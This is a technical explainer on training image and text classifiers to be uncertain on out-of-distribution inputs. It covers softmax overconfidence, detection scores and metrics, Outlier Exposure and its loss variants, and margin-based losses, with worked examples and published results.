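# Training classifiers to be uncertain on out-of-distribution inputs

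## Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier is trained on labelled examples from a fixed list of classes, and it assigns every picture it receives to one of those classes. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will therefore label a photograph of a house number "truck" or "bird". It often gives these wrong labels a high probability, though they would do little harm if the probability were low.

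An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the labelled training data. An input from another source is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier, which here normally means that it belongs to none of the classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the closed-set assumption, common in model design, that test inputs come from the training distribution. In practice, any kind of input can turn up. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model for certain skin lesions that is shown a different skin condition in the clinic, or skin with no lesion.

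One remedy is to include outliers in the training data and penalise confident predictions on them. This is necessary because of how a classifier computes its probabilities.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

A neural classifier with K classes ends in K numbers, one per class, known as logits. They can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

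$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and horse produces the logits 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add to 58.3, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The confidence is the largest of these, 93.6%. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes, and here it is 0.27. It would be 0 if one class had all the probability, and log 3, about 1.10, if each class had a third.

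Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so logits of 8, 5 and 4 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0. But doubling 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 93.6% to 99.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence on outliers to the softmax's fast-growing exponential, which makes near-uniform outputs uncommon.

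Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over the labelled examples. For the photograph above, the loss is 0.07 if the animal is a cat and 4.07 if it is a horse. Every term in the average comes from an in-distribution input. Two networks that agree on all the training images and disagree everywhere else have the same loss, so minimising it does not make a network spread its probability evenly over the classes when the input is a house number. The output for such an input depends on the architecture and on where the optimiser stopped. On the training images, the loss never quite reaches zero, so widening the gaps between logits can always lower it further, unless another term such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) limits them.

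Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how confident a handwritten-digit classifier was on unfamiliar inputs. Its mean confidence was 91% on random Gaussian noise and 92% on images of typeface characters. These numbers are useless as probabilities of being right. But real digits tended to score higher still, and a randomly chosen digit received higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image in about 90% of pairs. So even when confidence is misleading on its own, comparing it across inputs can still be informative, which makes detection possible.

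### Confidence far from the data

A stronger reason to expect overconfidence comes from the network's architecture and holds however well the training went. Many image networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space splits into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are $Vx + a$ for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows, then for almost any input $x$ the confidence at $\alpha x$ tends to 100% as the scaling factor $\alpha$ grows. They consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition.

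The proof is short. The points $\alpha x$ form a ray that starts at the origin. A convex region can meet a ray in only one unbroken stretch, because a ray that left the region and came back would break convexity. Finitely many regions therefore cut the ray into finitely many stretches, and one of them has to run on for ever. From that point outwards a single formula governs all the logits:

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

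where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. Take the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Since the rows differ, ties occur only for a negligible set of inputs, hence the "almost". The lead of this class over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and as the leads go to infinity, softmax gives the class all the probability. It is the doubling of the logits from the cat example, continued without end. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, only delays it.

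The result is specific to piecewise affine networks. Radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distance to the training points, provably approach equal probabilities far from those points. The matter is less settled for the smooth activations in many current networks. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) caution in *Exactness at Inference* that results about ReLU extrapolation do not automatically extend to these activations. The GELU network they measured diverged in both directions, although a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, which might suggest that the network would diverge in one direction and flatten in the other.

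The theorem does not directly apply to images, because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the ray soon leaves that range. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but when the researchers projected them back into the permitted range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. It is therefore easy to find valid images on which an ordinary network is far too confident. However, this result comes from particular trained networks, and no theorem shows that different training couldn't change it.

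### Three detection scores

A system flags outliers by computing a detection score for each input and comparing it with a threshold. Three common scores need only the logits of an existing classifier.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence itself, and a low value marks an outlier. With entropy, a high value marks an outlier. The choice between them seems to matter little in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax output from the uniform distribution, which is log K minus the entropy for K classes, and its detection results correlated highly with those of the maximum probability.

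Energy uses information that the other two discard. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

and treat high energy as the mark of an outlier. The logits 4, 1 and 0 have an energy of −4.07, and 8, 5 and 4 have an energy of −8.07, although the probabilities are identical. The overall level of the logits drops out of softmax and stays in the energy. The logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. In-distribution inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two parts work against each other, and Liu and colleagues argue that this is why confidence separates the groups poorly. They illustrate it with an object photograph and a house number whose confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

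However, energy does not always detect unfamiliar inputs along the rays in the ReLU theorem. On any ray where the winning logit increases with $\alpha$, the energy falls without limit, so the input looks increasingly in-distribution.

### Near and far outliers

*COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where known classes look different. OOD detection aims to detect semantic shift. A blurred photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift. It still shows a dog, so the classifier should recognise it.

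Near outliers look like the training data but belong to other classes, such as a new animal species shown to an animal classifier. Far outliers also look different from the training data, such as noise, textures or house numbers. The boundary between the two is partly a convention. For small datasets, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) groups outliers by the content of the images. ImageNet's thousand classes are too diverse for that, so the benchmark groups its outlier sets by how hard existing detectors found them.

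Most experiments draw on the same stock of public image collections:

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale handwritten digits |
| SVHN | Small colour images of house numbers, ten digit classes |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles |
| CIFAR-100 | Images of the same size and origin in 100 other classes |
| ImageNet-1K | About 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes |
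| Tiny ImageNet | 200 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels |
| Places365 | Photographs of scenes in 365 categories |
| LSUN | Scenes, in fewer categories than Places365; cropped and resized versions exist |
| iSUN | Natural scenes from an eye-tracking collection |
| Textures | Images of surfaces and patterns |
| NINCO | 5,879 hand-picked outliers for ImageNet classifiers |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | A vast web collection at 32 × 32 pixels, the source of both CIFAR sets and often of training outliers |

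For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet usually serve as near outliers, and SVHN, Textures and Places365 as far ones. Zhang and colleagues leave out the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because their visible artefacts make detection trivial. Liu and colleagues include resized LSUN as one of the six test sets in their averages.

### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

Two numbers dominate the results. A toy set of 20 in-distribution images and 20 outliers shows how they work, and how one of them can mislead. Suppose a detector uses confidence as its score:

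| Confidence | In-distribution images | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 99% | 12 | 0 |
| 95–99% | 0 | 2 |
| 80–95% | 7 | 0 |
| 40–80% | 0 | 18 |
| Below 40% | 1 | 0 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random outlier ranks as more unusual than a random in-distribution image. Pairing each of the 20 outliers with each of the 20 in-distribution images gives 400 pairs. The two outliers that the classifier is confident about each rank as more unusual than 12 in-distribution images, and the other 18 each rank as more unusual than 19. That makes 24 + 342 = 366 correctly ranked pairs and an AUROC of 91.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

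FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and its value for the same detector and images depends on which group counts as positive. If outliers are positive, the detector has to flag 19 of the 20 outliers. This puts the threshold between the two confident outliers, so the detector also wrongly flags 8 of the 20 in-distribution images, and FPR95 is 40%. If in-distribution images are positive, the detector has to accept 19 of them. It also wrongly accepts two outliers, so FPR95 is 10%. AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

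The literature uses both versions of FPR95. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts outliers as positive, so its FPR95 is the rate of false alarms on normal data. Liu and colleagues count normal data as positive, so theirs is the rate of missed outliers. Both papers test an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, scored by confidence, against SVHN. The AUROCs are almost equal, 91.8% and 91.9%, but the FPR95 is 28.8% in the first paper and 48.5% in the second. FPR95 figures can be compared only within each paper, so this gap is not evidence that the second baseline was worse.

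Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but switch, without explanation, between treating outliers and treating normal data as the positive class. Both conventions are still in use. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses normal data.

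The choice of positive class also affects how the threshold is set. If normal data is positive, the threshold depends only on normal data and stays the same for every outlier set, as it would have to in a deployed system. Treating outliers as positive instead gives each test set its own threshold, tuned to outliers that a real system would not have seen. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how much the miss rate at a single threshold can vary between outlier sets. They tested ODIN, a detector that uses confidence after temperature scaling and a small change to the input, with false alarms allowed on 5% of CIFAR-10 images. It missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet outliers, 11.4% of LSUN and 50.9% of SVHN, even though its AUROC on SVHN was about 90%.

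With the measures defined, the scores can face each other on ordinary classifiers trained without outliers. Zhang and colleagues report these AUROCs, in per cent, averaged over the outlier sets in each group:

| Training data | Confidence, near | Confidence, far | Energy, near | Energy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset) | 83.3 | 90.1 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
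| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 85.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |

Energy does better on far outliers in all four rows and slightly worse on near outliers in three. This advantage is smaller than Liu and colleagues' headline result, a drop in average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% on CIFAR-10. Their average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, so most of the gain is near the threshold used for FPR95.

Near outliers are usually harder to detect, but the CIFAR-100 row shows the opposite for both scores. The gap on ImageNet is wide partly because the benchmark sorts those outlier sets by difficulty.

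## Penalising confidence on training outliers

The classifiers in that comparison trained without outliers. Training outliers, which need no labels, enter through a second term in the loss, which penalises any prediction on them that departs from equal probability for every class:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\Big]$$

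The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled data. The second, weighted by λ, is the uniform-target loss, which is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction. The target for each outlier assigns probability 1/K to each of the K labels. Giving each outlier a single label, redrawn uniformly at random every time, would produce the same loss on average.

Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for "truck" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. The negative natural logarithm of the probability is 0.094 for truck and 4.605 for each of the others. The loss is the average of these values, (0.094 + 9 × 4.605)/10, or about 4.15. A uniform prediction has the lowest possible loss, log 10, or about 2.30. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) states this minimum as a lemma. It follows from the concavity of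 the logarithm, because the average of the $\log p_k$ cannot exceed the logarithm of the average probability, and the average probability over K classes is always 1/K.

Almost all of the 4.15 comes from the nine small probabilities, and truck contributes only 0.009. The loss therefore penalises confidence indirectly, by penalising the low probabilities that a confident prediction leaves for the other classes. If the network instead gave two classes 0.46 each and the other eight 0.01 each, its confidence would halve but the loss would fall only to 3.84. If it gave truck 0.19 and each other class 0.09, the loss would be 2.33, close to the minimum.

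### The gradient

Writing out the softmax turns the outlier term into a simple function of the logits:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log p_k = \log\sum_{j} e^{f_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k$$

Differentiating the first part with respect to the logit $f_i$ gives the softmax probability $p_i$, and the second part gives 1/K. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial f_i} = p_i - \frac{1}{K}$$

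In the truck example, the gradient is +0.81 for the truck logit and −0.09 for each of the other nine. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the truck logit and raises the others.

Ordinary cross-entropy has a gradient of the same form, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. A labelled photograph of a truck, also predicted at 0.91, has a gradient of −0.09 on the truck logit. If the two losses are weighted equally, the confident outlier's gradient on that logit is nine times as large in magnitude as the labelled truck's. The outlier's gradient shrinks as its predicted probabilities become more even, and it is zero when they are equal.

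The ten gradients add up to zero because the loss depends only on the differences between logits. The loss therefore does not directly control the logits' overall level, which affects the energy. Dhamija and colleagues prove that in a network whose last layer has no bias terms, the loss reaches its minimum when that layer's input feature vector is zero. In their experiments, the feature vectors of outliers became shorter. But they point out that the minimum can also occur at other vectors, and they propose a second loss, a margin loss, that controls the length directly.

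### Reversing the KL divergence

This method's loss has the same optimum as maximising the entropy of predictions on outliers, but it is a different loss, although descriptions of the method often say that it maximises entropy. Dhamija and colleagues call their version the Entropic Open-Set loss, but note that it is not exactly identical to entropy.

The difference lies in the direction of a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which changes when the two swap places. With U for the uniform distribution and H for entropy, the two directions are

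$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k - \log K, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U) = \log K - H(p)$$

The first is the uniform-target loss minus a constant, which has no effect on training. Minimising the second means maximising entropy. In the truck example the two divergences are nearly equal, 1.85 and 1.80, but their gradients are not. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, give the gradient of entropy, and reversing its sign gives the gradient of the entropy penalty:

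$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)}{\partial f_i} = p_i\big(\log p_i + H(p)\big)$$

For the truck logit this is 0.37, less than half of 0.81. The gap widens quickly as the prediction saturates, with one class taking almost all the probability. The table gives the gradient on the winning logit for ten classes, and its last column covers a third penalty, the logarithm of the largest probability.

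| Winning class | Each other class | Uniform-target loss | Entropy penalty | Log of largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 0.9991 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.0083 | 0.0009 |
| 0.999991 | 0.000001 | 0.90 | 0.00012 | 0.000009 |

The entropy gradient vanishes on the losing logits because the factor $p_i$ is close to zero. It vanishes on the winning logit, where $p_i$ is close to one, because both $\log p_i$ and the entropy are close to zero. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) derives the same pair of gradients for a language model that learns to match another model's predictions. As a class's probability falls to zero, its gradient approaches zero under one direction of the divergence and minus the target probability under the other, which here would be −1/K.

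An entropy penalty therefore has the least effect on the outliers about which the network is most confident, which are the ones that most need correcting. One advantage is that it can never exceed log K, whereas the uniform-target loss is unbounded and reaches 12.4 in the table's last row. A large collection of supposed outliers will probably contain some real trucks. The uniform-target loss keeps pushing the network's predictions on these towards equal probabilities at nearly full strength, while an entropy penalty has little effect on them once the network is confident.

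Pereyra and colleagues compared the two directions on labelled training data rather than outliers, with the aim of reducing overfitting. One direction corresponds to label smoothing, which mixes a small uniform share into every label, and the other to an entropy penalty. With only dropout, which randomly disables units during training, the test error on CIFAR-10 was 7.04%. Adding label smoothing reduced it to 6.89%, and adding the entropy penalty instead reduced it to 6.77%. The entropy penalty also did better in language modelling, but label smoothing was slightly ahead in translation. These results are weak evidence about outliers, because high confidence on a labelled example is often justified.

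Rounding can also make the entropy gradient vanish when a prediction is nearly uniform. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) gives an example in which two logits differ by 10⁻⁸ and standard 32-bit code returns a gradient of exactly zero. This hardly matters for outliers, since a prediction that close to uniform needs no correction.

### Penalising only the largest probability

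Hein and colleagues' training scheme uses the penalty in the table's last column, which targets confidence directly. Its gradient on the winning logit is $1 - p_{\max}$, which vanishes even faster than the entropy gradient when a prediction saturates. Near the uniform distribution the gradient stays large, so training can overshoot.

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had this kind of problem with a penalty on the largest probability, without the logarithm. Suppose there are three classes and the second has the highest probability for some outlier. The penalty pushes that probability down towards 1/3, and the probability of the first or third class rises to become the largest. On the next pass the penalty pushes that one down, which may bring the second class back up. In their experiments the largest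 probability for each outlier kept changing from one epoch (pass over the training data) to the next, which made a uniform output hard to reach.

To solve this, they penalised the sum of the absolute differences $|p_k - 1/K|$, which pulls all the probabilities towards 1/K at once. They also added a term that keeps the average confidence on labelled data close to the training accuracy. This combination of norms worked best of those they tried.

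The gradient of the absolute-difference penalty also vanishes as confidence approaches 1, falling on the winning logit from 0.16 at a confidence of 0.91 to 0.0018 at 0.9991. Yet Papadopoulos and colleagues applied the penalty to networks that they had already trained to good accuracy, and they report better detection than with the uniform-target loss. The weak gradient on saturated predictions therefore does not prevent the penalty from working in practice. Presumably many outliers start out less than saturated, and the weight updates that correct these also affect the rest. Training with outliers from the first step should reduce the problem further, because a newly initialised network is usually not very confident on any input.

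### From the confidence loss to Outlier Exposure

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) introduced the uniform-target loss to this literature in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They wrote the second term as $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$ and called the whole objective the confidence loss. They thought it might damage classification but found that it didn't, which they attributed to the expressive power of deep networks. A large network has enough capacity to be confident on one set of images and uncertain on another.

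Their experiments show that the loss can greatly improve detection, but that its effect depends heavily on the training outliers. They first trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of house numbers, the loss raised the share of LSUN scenes detected from 46.3% to 100%, although training had included no LSUN images. Accuracy on house numbers rose from 93.8% to 94.2%.

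Lee and colleagues then swapped the two datasets. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers detected 99.8% of house numbers, up from 13.7%. But its detection of Tiny ImageNet fell from 13.6% to 9.9%, and of LSUN from 14.0% to 10.5%. The loss improved detection of the training outliers but not of other photographs. Even the good results are somewhat inflated, because they tuned the weight, batch size and learning rate on 1,000 images from each outlier dataset.

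Lee and colleagues responded by training a second network to generate outliers close to the normal data. In 2018 three groups tried other sources of outliers. Dhamija and colleagues used handwritten letters as outliers for a digit classifier. Hein and colleagues used blurred noise, half of it made by shuffling the pixels of training images and half drawn at random. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used very large and varied collections of real images or text, and named the approach Outlier Exposure. Their loss for classifiers is the same as Lee and colleagues' apart from a constant, so the main innovation was the data. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a sufficiently diverse collection would teach a network to detect kinds of outlier that the collection did not contain.

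### The training procedure

Each training step draws one batch of labelled examples and one batch of outliers and passes both through the network. It averages the ordinary cross-entropy over the first batch and the uniform-target loss over the second, adds the two with the weight λ, and updates the network. At test time nothing changes. The network has the same K outputs, a detector can use the same confidence score as before, and there is no extra computation. (An extra output for "none of these" is a separate design.)

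Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, while Lee and colleagues searched between 0 and 2. Changing the proportion of outliers in the training data can have the same effect as changing λ. Hein and colleagues filled half of every batch with noise, which corresponds to a weight of 1. Dhamija and colleagues use a loss with no separate weight, so the proportion of outliers determines how much they count.

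Outlier Exposure can be used to train a classifier from scratch or to fine-tune one that is already trained. In their main experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues briefly fine-tuned trained classifiers with the extra term, for ten epochs on CIFAR. They found that training from scratch with outliers could improve detection further, but it requires repeating the whole training run.

The CIFAR and SVHN classifiers used training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding images that also appear in CIFAR. The Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, which take larger pictures, used outliers from the roughly 22,000-class version of ImageNet, excluding the 1,000 standard classes. The text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia articles. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a subset of 300,000 images in their code repository, *outlier exposure*, for anyone who would rather not use 80 Million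 Tiny Images. They removed images with divisive metadata and images from the CIFAR, Places and LSUN classes, the latter of which reduces overlap with the usual test sets.

### The 2018 results and calibration

Hendrycks and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with the same classifiers after fine-tuning, using confidence as the detection score for both. Each figure below is a percentage averaged over several sets of test outliers. The error rate is the paper's FPR95, the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers (90% for text).

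| Training data | Error rate before | Error rate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts by topic) | 42.4 | 4.9 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| TREC (questions by type) | 43.5 | 0.8 | 82.1 | 99.3 |
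| SST (film reviews by sentiment) | 74.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 89.3 |

The gains are large in every row except the first, where there was little room for improvement, but the averages include some easy cases. Three of the eight outlier sets for CIFAR-10 are synthetic noise or blobs, on which the error rate dropped below 1%. On CIFAR-100, the outlier set most similar to CIFAR-10, it only dropped from 43.5% to 28.0%.

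Hendrycks and colleagues also tested calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. They mixed outliers into the test data and counted every prediction on an outlier as wrong, since no available label could be right. They applied temperature scaling to classifiers trained with and without Outlier Exposure, then compared their calibration error, a root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy. Outlier Exposure reduced the error from 19.4% to 9.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 22.3% to 4.8% for SVHN.

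The loss lowers confidence on inputs that the test always counts as errors, so some improvement was to be expected. But the improvement also shows that the lower confidence carried over to outliers from other sources. Even a uniform prediction is slightly overconfident by this measure, since with ten classes its confidence is 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rescaling confidence so that 1/K, where K is the number of classes, becomes zero and 1 stays at 1.

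### Later measurements and a criticism of the uniform target

In more recent tests, the gains held up on CIFAR-10 but not on every dataset. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, retested Outlier Exposure on OpenOOD v1.5, with confidence as the baseline score. They count normal data as positive, so their FPR95 isn't comparable with the error rates above. For CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 48.2% to 19.8% on near outliers and from 31.7% to 13.1% on far ones. For ImageNet-200, with the other 800 ImageNet classes as training outliers, FPR95 fell only from 54.8% to 52.6% on near outliers, and AUROC on far outliers dropped from 90.1% to 88.2%.

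Classification accuracy fell slightly, from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.4% to 85.8% on ImageNet-200. That mostly supports Lee and colleagues' early finding, at least for ordinary test images. On altered images of the known classes, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that accuracy fell by more than 10%.

Wan and colleagues blame part of the remaining detection error on the uniform target. In their example, the classes are cat, dog and truck, and a school bus is the outlier. A school bus is more like a truck than a cat, but the uniform target assigns both classes the same probability. They call this over-softening and argue that it limits the separation between normal data and outliers.

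Their alternative target is the network's own prediction, softened by dividing the logits by a learned temperature between 1 and 10. At a temperature of 3.5, for example, the earlier prediction of 0.91 for truck and 0.01 for each other class gives a target of 0.29 for truck and 0.08 for each of the others. This lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by a further 2.4 percentage points for near outliers and 2.5 for far ones. On ImageNet-200, AUROC for far outliers recovered to 89.2%, still below the ordinary classifier's.

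The gains may come more from pushing predictions less strongly than from changing where they end up. At any temperature above 1, a prediction equals its own softened version only if it is uniform, so this loss also favours equal probabilities in the end. With either target, an outlier keeps producing a gradient until its prediction is uniform, even if a detector could already reject it easily.

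## Losses that stop at a margin

A detector only needs outliers and normal images to score on different sides of a threshold, so a margin loss penalises the network only while the scores of the two groups are too close together. Most such losses use a hinge, max(0, *a*), where *a* is the amount by which the scores fall short of the desired gap. While *a* is positive, gradient descent reduces it. Once *a* reaches zero, the hinge has no gradient, and only the classification loss continues to change the network.

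A loss that stops at a margin may also harm classification less than the uniform-target loss, which keeps pulling an outlier's logits together. The network uses the same weights for every input, so flattening the logits for an outlier such as a school bus may also flatten those for an in-distribution truck.

These losses add an extra setting, the margin. The right value depends on the score and the network, and researchers usually choose it with a validation set of outliers.

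### A margin on average entropy

Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, apply the hinge to entropy:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta \max\big(0,\; m + \bar H_{\text{in}} - \bar H_{\text{out}}\big)$$

Here $\bar H_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{out}}$ are the mean entropies of the predictions on normal data and on training outliers, m is the margin and β is a weight. Suppose the means are 0.5 on outliers and 0.2 on normal data. With m = 0.4, the value in their experiments, the hinge is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1 before weighting by β. It reaches zero if the outlier mean rises to 0.6 or the normal mean falls to 0.1.

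The loss can thus fall because the network becomes less sure about outliers or because it becomes surer about normal data. On normal data, the loss favours whichever class the network already ranks highest, even if that class is wrong, and the cross-entropy term has to correct this.

A gap of 0.4 is small, since entropy can reach 2.30 with ten classes. The prediction of 0.91 for truck and 0.01 for each other class has an entropy of 0.50. If every outlier received a prediction like that and the normal images averaged an entropy of 0.1 or less, the hinge would be zero. That gap is enough for detection, but a user who read the 91% as a probability would be badly misled. The hinge also depends only on averages, so a few very confident outliers can go uncorrected as long as the others keep the mean high.

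### Left-out classes as training outliers

Vyas and colleagues took their training outliers from the labelled data. They split the classes at random into five groups and trained five networks, each with a different group as outliers and the other four as normal data. On CIFAR-100, each network learned 80 classes and treated images of the remaining 20 as outliers. The method still needs a small validation set of real outliers, for which they used iSUN. At every epoch, they saved the version that did best on this set, as long as its accuracy stayed within 2% of the best so far.

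At test time, each of the five networks processes the image and assigns zero probability to the classes it left out. The method then averages the five probability vectors to choose the label. For the detection score, each network divides its logits by 1,000 and adds the largest resulting probability to the negative entropy, and the method averages the results. A normal image belongs to a left-out class for only one of the five networks, so the other four should give it a high score, while all five should give a real outlier a low score. Like ODIN, the method slightly changes the image before scoring it. Here the change lowers the entropy, which raises the scores of normal images more than those of outliers.

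Vyas and colleagues tested the loss itself by training the same ensemble on CIFAR-100 in three ways and measuring how well it detected iSUN images. All figures are percentages.

| Treatment of the left-out classes | AUROC | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One extra class for all of them | 69.0 | 54.2 |
| Entropy difference without a margin | 88.3 | 73.0 |
| Entropy difference with a margin | 95.7 | 80.0 |

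They attribute the second row's results to overfitting. The seven-point drop in accuracy fits that explanation, since it suggests that the outlier term was interfering with classification. The choice of outliers may have made the overfitting worse, because each network had to be unsure about some CIFAR-100 classes and confident about others that look much like them, and it could do this by memorising individual images. However, the ablation has only one result per loss, so it doesn't show whether a smaller β would have fixed the version without a margin. Selecting the networks using iSUN probably makes all three rows look better than they should.

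The final performance also depends on more than the margin. When Vyas and colleagues left out the small change to the input, the AUROC of the margin-trained ensemble fell to 90.8%, and the share of outliers it missed rose from 23.0% to 53.5%. How they split the classes mattered too. They sorted the classes into related groups and spread each group across the five splits, so that every left-out class would tend to have closely related classes among the normal ones. This gave an AUROC of 91.6%, clearly worse than random splitting.

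### The failure on noise

The ensemble did much better than ODIN on photographs. With a WideResNet (a common image network) trained on CIFAR-100, it cut the share of missed outliers from 55.9% to 24.5% on resized Tiny ImageNet and from 56.5% to 16.5% on resized LSUN. But it missed 99.9% of images made of uniform random noise, compared with 0.1% for ODIN.

The ensemble's AUROC on the same noise was still 83.4%, because the noise images scored lower than most CIFAR-100 images but higher than the lowest-scoring 5%. At the best threshold, the error rate on an equal mix of noise and CIFAR-100 images was 14.9%.

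The result also depended heavily on chance. Over five random splits of the classes, the same kind of network missed 47.7% of the noise on average, with a standard deviation of 47.2 points, so some ensembles missed nearly all of it and others hardly any. On resized LSUN the standard deviation was only 6.1 points. Results on noise probably varied more because the training outliers were all photographs of objects, so the loss did not determine the entropy of a prediction on noise.

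### A ranking margin for likelihoods

An entropy margin needs a classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues used a different margin for density models, which estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution and have no classes to be uncertain about. Their model was PixelCNN++, a network that predicts an image pixel by pixel. They scored each image by its negative log-likelihood (NLL) divided by the number of pixels, so that a high score marks an outlier. After training on CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned the model for two epochs with the penalty

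$$\max\big\{0,\; N + \mathrm{NLL}(x_{\text{in}}) - \mathrm{NLL}(x_{\text{out}})\big\}$$

where N is the number of pixels. Dividing through by N shows that the outlier's score has to exceed the normal image's by one unit. If the normal image scores 3 and the outlier 2.5, the penalty is 1.5 per pixel, and it disappears once the outlier scores 4.

The hinge matters more for NLL than for entropy, because entropy cannot exceed log K and NLL has no upper limit. Without the hinge, the model could lower its loss indefinitely by assigning outliers ever lower probability, even if its estimates for normal images got worse.

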